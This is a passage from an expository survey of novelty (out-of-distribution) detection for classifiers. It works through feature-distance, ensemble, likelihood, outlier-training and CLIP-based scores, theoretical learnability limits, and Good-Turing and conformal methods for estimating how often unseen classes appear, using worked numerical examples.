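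### Distances between features

Other detectors use the layer just before the class scores, which turns each input into a list of numbers called its features. Inputs with similar features lie close together in the resulting space.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarize each class by its average feature vector, μ_c. A single matrix, Σ, describes how the training examples spread around their averages. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

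D(*x*) = min_c (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)

where *f*(*x*) is the input's feature vector. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ compares each difference with the normal spread in that direction. Suppose that examples typically vary by 3 units in one feature and by 0.5 in another, and that the features vary independently. An input 3 units from the average in the more variable feature has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1. If the same 3 units are in the steadier feature, the squared distance is (3/0.5)² = 36. Ordinary distance would treat the two inputs alike.

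Lee and colleagues also combine distances from several layers of the network. Once someone has labelled examples of a new class, the designer can add it to the detector by computing its average and updating Σ, without retraining the network.

The summary is accurate if the features of every class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same spread. Lee and colleagues find this plausible because such clouds would produce probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax can also take features with other shapes as input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

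Sun and colleagues therefore assume no particular shape for the distribution of features. They scale the feature vectors of all the training images to length one and store them, then scale a new input's vector the same way and score it by its distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, they used a *k* of 50. Using a distant neighbour rather than the nearest makes it harder for one odd training image to make every input near it count as familiar.

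The threshold comes from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses the method to test for outliers, computes the same distance for every reference example and sorts the results. With 1,000 examples and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

Scaling the feature vectors to the same length improved detection in Sun and colleagues' tests. But according to van den Bergh and colleagues, unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors, so the nearest-neighbour score loses information that scores based on the size of the logits can use.

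Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, still treat Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances as the main reference points. The Mahalanobis distance uses a compact summary of the data but assumes a fixed shape, while nearest neighbours adapt to any shape but require the detector to store many examples. As a compromise, they divide each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. The simplest version of their score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

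All these methods measure whether an input's features are unusual, so they can miss an unfamiliar object whose features resemble those of a familiar class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than guessing.

### Disagreement between networks

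In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's answer is the average of the networks' probabilities, and how much their predictions differ can serve as a novelty score.

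Suppose that three of five networks call the airplane a cat with probability 0.95, and the other two call it a dog with probability 0.95. The average is 59% cat and 41% dog. An ambiguous animal might get the same average because every network gives it 59% and 41%. To tell the cases apart, researchers use entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split:

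entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

For the airplane this is 0.98 = 0.29 + 0.69, and for the ambiguous animal it is 0.98 = 0.98 + 0. Disagreement can therefore separate novelty from ambiguity, which a single softmax output cannot do.

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks fail in different ways. If five networks trained on cats and dogs have all learned the same shortcut and call an airplane a cat, their disagreement is zero. The networks also share the same list of classes, so their disagreement reflects doubt about which listed label fits. Li and colleagues add that this doubt shrinks with more training data. With unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty about the model's parameters would vanish, but the model could still encounter an airplane. Disagreement measures how much the training data leaves the choice of label open,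 and enough images of cats and dogs may make the networks agree on a label even for an airplane.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns what the training inputs look like without having to sort them into classes. Many such models can estimate a probability density *p*(*x*), which is high for common kinds of input and low for rare ones. Flagging low-density inputs seems to be the most direct approach.

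But a rare input is not necessarily foreign. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is foreign depend on the ratio *p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x*), and the generative model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data is centred on 0 and foreign data on 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density is 0.054 at −2 and 0.130 at 1.5, so a likelihood detector flags −2 first. Yet foreign data is about 400 times less likely than familiar data to produce −2, and 2.7 times as likely to produce 1.5. The detector ranks the two values in the wrong order even though its model of the familiar data is perfect.

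Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Putting the same measurements on a logarithmic scale changes which values have a low density, but not the ratio. In practice, the errors can be systematic. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.046 at telling house numbers from photographs of everyday objects and animals, meaning it nearly always ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the kind of image the model was trained on.

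One method uses a generative model to score inputs without estimating their probability density. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds increasing amounts of noise to an input and records the model's prediction of that noise at each level. It then computes the total size of the predictions and how abruptly they change between levels, and compares both numbers with the values for about 100 familiar images. The same model can be used for other kinds of image without retraining if the user supplies new reference images. Because the score measures how closely the model's predictions for the input resemble those for the reference images, it is closer to a nearest-neighbour test than to a likelihood.

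### Training with examples of other things

The methods so far mostly take a finished classifier and add a score. A designer can also change the training. Outlier exposure, which dates from 2018, adds a collection of images from outside the known classes and teaches the network to be undecided about them. The quantity to minimize is:

(average loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers against equal probabilities)

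The weight α sets how much the outliers count in the training loss. For a cat-dog classifier, the target for a photograph of a boat is 50% cat and 50% dog. A prediction of 95% and 5% gives a loss of 1.52, while an even split gives 0.69, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the prediction towards an even split. After training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

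Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy, penalizing familiar images whose energy rises above one limit and outliers whose energy falls below another. Unlike ordinary training, this directly constrains the overall level of the scores.

A network trained in this way learns to assign low confidence to inputs that resemble the outliers it was trained on. Whether it does the same for other unfamiliar inputs depends on the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues found that the training helped with most of the unseen classes they tried, but not with handwritten digits, which look very unlike photographs. Accuracy on altered versions of the known classes, such as noisy images, also fell by more than 10%, presumably because the network had learned to assign low confidence to much of what looked unusual.

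*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equal probabilities that outlier exposure uses as a target, on the grounds that they teach the network to ignore resemblances between outliers and known classes. A school bus, for example, looks much more like a truck than a cat, but its target would be one third each for cat, dog and truck. *AOE* instead uses a softened version of the network's own answer, dividing the scores by a number called a temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 3, an outlier with scores of (6, 1, 0) gets a target of about 76%, 14% and 10%. The method adjusts the temperature during training to move the target towards an even split while keeping the order of the classes.

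The other training method adds a class for "anything else" and labels the outliers with it. At test time, the probability the model assigns to that class can serve as the novelty score.

Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines showed that the extra class can do very badly when later inputs differ from the outliers in training. In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues reported more favourable results when they compared the extra class with methods that push the features or scores of outliers towards zero, a group in which they include outlier exposure. When the outliers resembled some of the known classes, these methods also shrank the features of those classes and made the classes hard to recognize, a failure they call magnitude collapse. The extra class avoided this because the network could separate the outliers without shrinking any features. It did consistently well on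 both small and large image collections.

The two findings are compatible. The extra class measures whether an input looks more like the supplied outliers than like the known classes. Li and colleagues used only two classes as outliers and tested on nearly a hundred others. In the harder tests by van den Bergh and colleagues, the known classes, the training outliers and the unseen classes were all similar in meaning, so the outliers better represented the unseen classes.

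### Comparing an image with words

With vision-language models, a user can describe the "anything else" class in words instead of photographs. CLIP, the best-known early example, learned from many captioned images. It converts images and text into vectors of the same length, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. A user can build a classifier by writing "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the text whose vector is closer to the image's. Such a classifier is "zero-shot", meaning it needs no training images for the particular task.

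Esmaeilpour and colleagues and Ming and colleagues both published novelty detectors based on CLIP in 2022. The simplest kind applies softmax to the similarities between an image and the listed labels and flags the image if the highest probability is low. As before, an unfamiliar image can still get a high probability. Suppose a photograph of an airplane has a similarity of 0.20 to the cat text and 0.17 to the dog text. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the gap of 0.03 becomes 3 and the airplane again gets a 95% probability of being a cat. A smaller multiplier only makes the probabilities less extreme.

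Negative labels are a way around this. The designer adds many words for things that are not on the list, for example by taking nouns from a dictionary and dropping those close in meaning to a listed class, or by asking a language model for suggestions. The familiarity score is the share of the total that goes to the real labels:

S(*x*) = Σ_listed exp(*s*/τ) / (Σ_listed exp(*s*/τ) + Σ_negative exp(*s*/τ))

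where *s* is the similarity between the image and a label, and dividing by τ = 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100. If "airplane" happens to be among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.28, the listed labels keep less than 0.1% of the total. The exact word isn't necessary. If the only close negative label is "bridge", with a similarity of 0.22, the share for cat and dog still falls to about 12%.

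Negative labels are in effect an added class made of text, so they also depend on the designer's choices. A word too close to a listed class, such as "kitten" for a cat classifier, would cause false alarms, and an object that resembles none of the negative words may still pass as a cat. But a dictionary covers far more kinds of things than any collection of outlier photographs a designer is likely to assemble.

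The score measures whether the listed words describe the image better than the other words do. That is closer to what the designer wants to know than a distance or a softmax probability is, but it depends on concepts the model already has. CLIP has probably processed many captions that mention airplanes, so an airplane is not new to the model even when it is missing from the user's list. For an object that no training caption described, the method has to rely on whatever resemblance it has to things people have already named.

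## What has been proved about detecting classes never seen

All these scores fail on some inputs. Learning theorists have asked whether a better score could avoid such failures, or whether examples of the known classes contain too little information about everything else. The answer depends on what a designer can assume about inputs that nobody has collected.

### What it means to learn detection

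*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard definition of learning from examples. A learner receives *n* labelled examples, all from the known classes. It picks a rule from its hypothesis space, the set of rules it can represent. Each rule assigns every input to a known class or to an extra class, "unknown". A rule's risk is its average penalty for mistakes on a mixture of inputs from known and unknown classes.

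A "case" pairs one source of familiar inputs with one source of foreign inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of cases if the learner's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule as the number of training examples, *n*, grows, at a rate that holds for every case in the collection.

In ordinary classification, later inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so more examples bring the learner closer to the best rule. In detection, some later inputs come from a foreign source that is absent from training. Many cases differ only in that source and give the learner the same training data, so it needs a single rule that works in all of them.

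### Familiar and foreign inputs that look the same

Fang and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds if the collection contains every possible case. The only exception is a trivial hypothesis space, in which every rule separates known from unknown in the same way.

The difficulty comes from overlap. Suppose that some wildcats, which count as foreign, look exactly like house cats in photographs. If 1% of such photographs show wildcats, the best rule accepts them all as cats, and if 99% do, the best rule rejects them all. The training photographs of house cats are the same either way. For learning to be possible, the following must hold in every case and for every share α of foreign inputs:

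min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

R_in is the risk on familiar inputs, R_out the risk on foreign inputs, and R_α the risk on the mixture. Each minimum is the lowest risk any available rule can achieve. If we treat the known classes as one, a rule that accepts everything has an R_in of zero and a rule that rejects everything has an R_out of zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is above zero because any rule makes some mistakes on photographs that could come from either source.

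Fang and colleagues reach a similar result for AUROC, even though it does not depend on the share of foreign inputs. Suppose the familiar inputs are two pictures, A and B, in equal numbers, and a foreign source produces only copies of A. The best detector ranks A as less familiar than B and has an AUROC of 0.75, counting ties as half. If the foreign source produces only copies of B instead, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.25. No learner can reach 0.75 in both cases, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

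### Why separation is not enough

Most unseen classes do not look exactly like known ones, so Fang and colleagues next exclude overlap between the two. They prove that detection can still be impossible to learn. Their theorem applies when some rule rejects each input, when there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and when the set of available rules, called the hypothesis space, has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it is an obstacle in detection because the border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs may have any shape, and a limited set of rules cannot match every shape.

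The impossibility no longer holds if there are finitely many possible inputs and the hypothesis space contains almost every rule. Digital images meet the first condition, but even 32 × 32 pixel colour images, with 256 levels for each colour, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. A learner could satisfy the theorem by memorizing every image it has seen and rejecting the rest, which would be useless with any realistic number of examples.

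A more practical condition is a minimum gap between familiar and foreign inputs. Fang and colleagues find that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible risk if this gap exists, the possible inputs fill a closed and bounded region, and the known classes are themselves learnable. But the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and there was none in the network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped.

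Detection can also be learnable when familiar and foreign inputs lie close together, provided that two assumptions hold. The designer must know, to within a fixed factor, how common each possible input is in an equal mix of familiar and foreign inputs, and some rule in a hypothesis space of limited complexity must make no mistakes. The excess risk then falls almost as fast as 1/√*n*. The first assumption helps because familiar and foreign inputs together must fill a known region, so any part without familiar inputs must contain foreign ones. But it requires the designer to know a lot about inputs that nobody has seen, and Fang and colleagues still call it an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

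### Letting the sample size depend on the case

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability. That definition, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability, requires that, for any desired accuracy, one sample size be enough in every case. Under their weaker, non-uniform definition, the learner may draw as many examples as the case requires, as long as it eventually stops.

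They also propose a cautious method called the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. The learner considers every permitted case that could have produced its training examples, and accepts an input only if it is familiar in all of them. As long as the real case is among those permitted, the learner never accepts a foreign input, though it may reject familiar ones.

Suppose the only measurement is weight and the training examples are cats of 3, 4.5 and 7 kg. Suppose also that the range of possible cat weights is convex, which in one dimension means it has no gaps, and that no foreign animal's weight falls within it. Any convex range that includes 3 and 7 kg also includes every weight between them, so the learner accepts any weight from 3 to 7 kg. It rejects 7.1 kg because the heaviest possible cat might weigh 7 kg and a foreign animal might weigh slightly more.

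Given *n* examples from any continuous distribution, a new example from the same distribution falls outside their range with probability 2/(*n* + 1). That is 50% after three examples and 1% after 199. The sample size needed to reach a given probability is therefore the same for every continuous distribution.

If we replace convexity with the assumption that every foreign animal's weight differs from every possible cat weight by more than 1 kg, the learner can accept anything within 1 kg of an example, which gives 2 to 5.5 kg and 6 to 8 kg. With the same three cats as examples, it now rejects an animal of 5.8 kg, which it accepted under convexity, and accepts one of 7.5 kg, which it rejected.

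Garov and Chaudhuri's main results are as follows:

| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the case | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A known minimum gap | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs also span no more than a known distance |
| No overlap, and a density of known smoothness | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs also span no more than a known distance |
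| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and no familiar probability concentrated on its boundary | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row strengthens the earlier negative result, which applied only to hypothesis spaces of limited complexity. Suppose cats can have any weight from 3 to 7 kg except within one tiny hole, and the foreign animal's weight lies in the hole. However many cats the learner weighs, the hole might be too small for the examples to reveal. If the learner accepts the weights between its examples, it accepts the foreign animal. If it rejects them, it rejects almost every new cat. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some case of this kind. When 10%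 of inputs are foreign, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. They use the same construction to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when limited complexity is enough.

Smoothness helps because a smooth density has no sudden changes. If familiar inputs become gradually rarer towards the border with foreign ones, a learner can divide the space into small cells and accept only inputs from cells that contain enough examples, while rejecting few familiar inputs.

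Convexity works less well in two dimensions than in one. If nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, joining any finite number of them with straight lines gives a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the learner rejects almost every new familiar input. The last row of the table excludes this case by requiring that none of the familiar probability lie exactly on the edge. That probability could still lie in a very thin ring just inside the edge, and the thinner the ring, the more examples the learner needs, so no single sample size works for every distribution.

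### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri also extend the "no free lunch" theorem, a classic result about the limits of learning without assumptions. They show that no sample size is enough for all cases if the familiar and foreign sources can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs between them in every possible way and probability can shift freely within each source.

The proof starts with a sample size that someone claims is enough, say 100. Of 300 objects, 200 are chosen at random to be familiar, and the other 100 are foreign. After the learner sees 100 draws from the familiar objects, at least 200 objects remain unseen. If every draw was different, half of the unseen objects are foreign, and the learner has no evidence about which half. Accepting all the unseen objects gets every foreign input wrong, while rejecting them all gets at least half of the familiar inputs wrong. If α is the fraction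 of inputs that are foreign, the learner's worst-case expected error is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. With 10% foreign inputs, this bound is 10%, the same as the error with no detector.

This conclusion does not apply to a learner that can keep sampling. In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithms, the learner first draws enough examples to estimate how widely the familiar inputs spread. About 60 examples are enough to be 95% sure of finding a ball that contains 95% of the familiar inputs. The learner then calculates how many more examples it needs.

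The number of examples needed can be enormous. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof for inputs with a known gap divides the space into cells smaller than the gap and requires enough examples to put at least one in nearly every cell that matters. If the familiar inputs span 10 units and the gap is 1 unit, the proof allows for up to 20 cells in one dimension, and about 2,400 examples ensure an error below 5% with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions, it allows for about 10¹⁸ cells. The features inside an image classifier usually have hundreds of dimensions, so these positive theorems do not explain why detectors trained on ordinary datasets work as well as they do. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge this and suggest that the datasets may have convenient properties and that theorists should study average cases instead of the worst.

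The learner must also know the size of the gap or the degree of smoothness in advance. Familiar examples can provide evidence about how smooth the familiar density is, but not about how far away an unseen class lies.

### Learning from positive examples

Related theoretical work treats the known classes as a single concept and examines when positive examples alone are enough to learn it. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note that detection with one known class is a problem of this kind. The standard learner accepts an input only if every concept consistent with the examples includes it, a rule that closely resembles the maximal zero OOD risk procedure.

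This learner requires both the set of concepts and the set of all overlaps between finitely many of them to have a finite VC dimension. Intervals on a line meet the requirement, because the overlap of two intervals is another interval. Regions on one side of a straight line in the plane are easy to learn from positive and negative examples, but they fail the requirement because their overlaps include polygons with any number of sides, and the set of such polygons has an infinite VC dimension. The example of cats whose weight range has a hole in it fails for the same reason, because overlaps between such ranges can have any number of holes.

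Ben-David and colleagues settle a harder version of the problem, in which the learner must choose one of the original concepts rather than an overlap between them. Learning then also needs a limit on how often the learner accepts inputs that the examples do not require it to accept. For some sets of concepts, only a learner that chooses partly at random can succeed.

### Every detector has a blind spot

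These theorems concern what a learner can find out from examples. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead assume that the detector knows the familiar source perfectly. They prove that even then, for almost any novelty score, there is a different source that the detector can distinguish from the familiar one no better than by guessing.

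For example, a detector that scores each face of a fair die by its probability gives all six the same score, so it cannot notice a loaded die that always lands on six. Someone who watched many throws would notice quickly, but a classifier usually has to judge one input at a time. The same problem affects any score that gives some different inputs the same number, as any score for photographs must. A foreign source can produce only some of the photographs that share each score and still have the same overall distribution of scores as the familiar source. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs then flags exactly 5% of foreign ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that several such sources can exist at once, and that the score cannot separate them from one another either.

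The theorem rules out a detector that works for every possible difference in source, so a designer has to specify which differences matter. This is less limiting than it sounds, because some differences involve no unseen class. The loaded die shows no new face, and a source that produces familiar photographs in different proportions contains no new class. Few designers would want a detector to flag inputs from such a source.

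### Why density is not enough

Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs supplies only the denominator of the ratio *p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x*), which is why likelihood detectors can rank inputs wrongly. If a share α of inputs is foreign, the odds that *x* is foreign are this ratio multiplied by the odds of meeting any foreign input:

odds = (α / (1 − α)) × *p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x*)

In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, with familiar inputs from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs from N(2, 1), the ratio is exp(2*x* − 2), which rises steadily with *x*. If the foreign inputs follow N(−2, 1) instead, it is exp(−2*x* − 2), which falls. With 10% foreign inputs, the probabilities are:

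| *x* | Familiar density | Chance of being foreign if foreign inputs follow N(2, 1) | Chance of being foreign if foreign inputs follow N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.03% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 23% | 0.07% |

The density of the familiar data is the same in both cases, but which value is more suspicious differs. No amount of familiar data would show which column applies.

Li and colleagues also show that a less accurate model of the familiar inputs can detect foreign inputs better. With foreign inputs centred on 2, a detector that uses the true familiar density has an AUROC of about 0.855. If the model wrongly places the centre of the familiar inputs at −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919, and it approaches the maximum of 0.921 as the modelled centre moves further left. The error helps because it makes the detector flag high values first. If the foreign inputs were centred on −2 instead,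 the same error would push the AUROC towards 0.079.

They found a similar effect in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. When they replaced each class's fitted spread with a cruder one, the model described familiar images less well but detected a set of foreign images better.

Density can also reflect distinctions that the designer does not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will score dogs as far more novel than cats, even though the training data contains both.

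Zhang and colleagues defend the use of density when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, since a perfect model would then give every foreign input a density of zero and detect them all. They argue that this is usually the case with images, because nobody would expect a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, however large, to contain a house number. On this view, models rate house numbers as familiar because their density estimates are slightly wrong. The argument does not apply to Li and colleagues' example, where both normal distributions cover the whole line and therefore overlap.

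The two accounts are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues are probably right about house numbers. But a model trained on a finite sample must give some density to images it has not seen, or it would reject new photographs of cats. How it spreads that density depends on its design as well as on the data, so a designer cannot be sure of getting the perfect model.

Some researchers propose measuring typicality instead of density, meaning whether an input resembles what the familiar source usually produces. Points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions nearly all lie about 100 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. A detector that measures distance from the centre would therefore flag a point at the centre, but one that averages the 10,000 coordinates would classify that point as typical, because its average is zero, the mean of the distribution.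 Li and colleagues conclude that typicality, like density, depends on a choice about which features matter.

### The catch-all again

The unknown *p*(*x* | foreign) is the same kind of quantity that philosophers could not supply for the catch-all, although Li and colleagues do not draw the comparison. Both are averages over possibilities that nobody has listed. A detector needs the probability of a photograph given "none of the known classes", just as the woman who smelled musk in her garden needed the probability of that smell given "neither a cat nor a dog".

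A Bayesian may assume a prior distribution for inputs from unseen classes. A designer who trains a network on a collection of outlier images makes a similar assumption, that inputs from unseen classes will resemble those images. The assumption can be good, but data from the known classes cannot confirm it.

Unlabelled inputs from actual use can supply some of the missing information, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit for detectors that use them to set their threshold. Suppose that a detector may flag at most 5% of familiar inputs and that high novelty scores have become more common. The cause could be that 10% of inputs are now foreign, with scores like those of the most unusual familiar inputs, or that the familiar inputs themselves have changed. If the scores look identical in both cases, a detector that keeps to its 5% limit in the second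 case can catch at most 34% of the foreign inputs in the first.

### Uncertainty that shrinks with more data

Bayesian methods seem to avoid the problem. They extend the idea behind ensembles by keeping a probability distribution over all possible values of a network's parameters, instead of training a handful of networks.

Li and colleagues object to ensembles because uncertainty about the parameters shrinks as familiar data grow, and the same objection applies here. In simple models, this uncertainty is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training images. Suppose it is 0.1 after 100 images and 0.01 after 10,000, and that an airplane's score is ten times the parameter. The uncertainty in the score then falls from 1 to 0.1. A detector that flags any uncertainty above 0.5 would catch the airplane after 100 images but miss it after 10,000, although the airplane is no more familiar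 than before.

To test this, Li and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer, with a probability distribution over its parameters, to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network without such a distribution.

The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter that matters, but in a large network they may not. Familiar images don't constrain the weight attached to a feature that never appears in them, so that weight stays uncertain however many images the designer adds. An airplane with this feature would still produce disagreement. Whether the airplane has such a feature depends on what the network learned to represent, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on cats and dogs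 to represent wings.

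## Estimating how often a new class will appear

The impossibility results above concern inputs from a separate source, but new classes often come from the same source as the old ones and are rare. For example, a survey of insects in a stream may keep finding species that nobody had caught there before. We can tell from past catches how often new species have been turning up, though not what the next one will look like.

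### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose that a biologist nets 50 insects from a stream and identifies them all:

| Species | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number caught | 20 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she uses these proportions as probabilities, species A gets 40%, B gets 28% and so on, and any species she hasn't caught gets 0%. Statisticians call the total probability of the uncaught species the "missing mass", as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is *M*₁/*n*, where *M*₁ is the number of species caught exactly once and *n* is the number of insects caught. Here it is 3/50, so the next insect has about a 6% chance of belonging to a new species.

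To see why this works, suppose the biologist was equally likely to have caught the same 50 insects in any order. The last insect was new to her if its species appears only once in the catch. This is true of three of the 50 insects, and each insect is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the fiftieth was new is 3/50. The chance for the fifty-first should be about the same, or slightly lower.

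The estimate goes back to 1940s work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists now estimate missing mass to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of genetic variation.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, whatever the true distribution. The typical error is therefore no more than about 11 percentage points with 50 items and 1.1 points with 5,000. Errors of this size matter much more when new classes are rare. An estimate from 1,000 items is always a multiple of 0.1%, so it cannot distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy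 counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator achieves a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

The count must also come from items as they naturally arrive. If a designer collects 1,000 photographs each of cats and dogs, no class has a single example, so the estimate is zero. That zero results from the designer's choice of classes, so it can't be used to predict how often the classifier will encounter a new class in use.

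### Prediction sets with a joker

The argument about the order of the catch relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to replace a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Suppose the biologist has a classifier for photographs of insects, along with 99 identified photographs that were not used to train it. She scores each photograph by how badly its correct label fits, for example by subtracting the classifier's probability for that label from one. For a new photograph, she computes the same score for every species on the list. She excludes any species whose score would be among the ten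 worst when added to the other 99, and keeps the rest. The correct species' score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the set includes that species 90% of the time.

This guarantee fails if the correct species may be missing from the list. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the Dirichlet process, a standard model in which the chance of a new label after *n* labels is θ/(θ + *n*), so a larger θ makes new labels more likely. If θ and *n* are both 100, the next label has a 50% chance of being new. Ordinary prediction sets contain only labels that have already appeared, so they include the correct label at most 50% of the time, even if the designer asked for 90%.

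Xie and colleagues therefore let the set include a "joker", which stands for every label that hasn't yet appeared, like the philosophers' catch-all. Including the joker in every set would make the guarantee easy to meet but the sets much less informative, so the method omits it when a test rules out a new label. The simplest test uses (*M*₁ + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is the Good-Turing estimate with the new item counted as another kind seen once. For the stream this is 4/51, or 7.8%, so if the biologist allows only a 5% risk of wrongly omitting the joker, she must include it for every insect.

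A better test also uses the insect's appearance. The biologist trains a detector on the species she has caught at least twice. She then counts how many of the three one-off insects look at least as much like those common species as the new insect does, adds one, and divides by 51:

| One-off insects that look at least as familiar | Result | Joker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | Omit |
| 1 | 3.9% | Omit |
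| 2 | 5.9% | Include |
| 3 | 7.8% | Include |

The 5% risk is measured across all insects, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An insect from a new species would be a fourth one-off, equally likely to take any of the four rows in the table. The test omits the joker in two of those rows, so it misses half of such insects. It still stays within the 5% limit because new species make up a small part of the catch. If new classes are rarer than the permitted risk, even a method that never includes the joker can meet the guarantee.

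The method then adds an ordinary prediction set for the listed labels, unless another test rules them all out and leaves only the joker. The error rates allowed for each step add up, so a designer who wants 90% coverage might allow 5% for wrongly omitting the joker, 4% for the ordinary set and 1% for the other test.

Xie and colleagues tried this on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming for 80% coverage with between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs. Ordinary sets fell short of the target when there were few labelled photographs and many of the people in the test were new. Sets with the joker reached it at every sample size. They chose how to divide the permitted error by trying different splits on the data. Their proof does not account for this step, so the tests are the only evidence that coverage still holds after it.

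Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, apply a similar idea to language models, whose possible answers nobody can list. They ask a model the same question several times and group answers that mean the same thing. If ten attempts give one answer six times, another twice and two others once each, the Good-Turing estimate is 2/10, so an eleventh attempt has about a 20% chance of producing a new answer. When the missing mass is high, the set of answers can include "everything else". On school mathematics problems with a 95% coverage target, the method included "everything else" for 16% of questions, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods that the researchers had adapted to allow that option.

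The 20% describes what the model might answer next, and that answer may be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an estimated missing mass of zero. The coverage guarantee therefore relies on a separate set of questions with known answers, which shows how often the model's attempts include the right one.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

These prediction sets require correct labels for a representative sample. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where a designer has a clean dataset of known classes and an unlabelled dataset that also contains some foreign inputs. The method guarantees that a detector will catch a chosen proportion of foreign inputs, provided the designer knows an upper bound on α, their share of the unlabelled dataset.

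It works by subtraction. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of inputs with a novelty score of *t* or less. The unlabelled data is a mixture, so:

*F*_foreign(*t*) = (*F*_mixed(*t*) − (1 − α) *F*_clean(*t*)) / α

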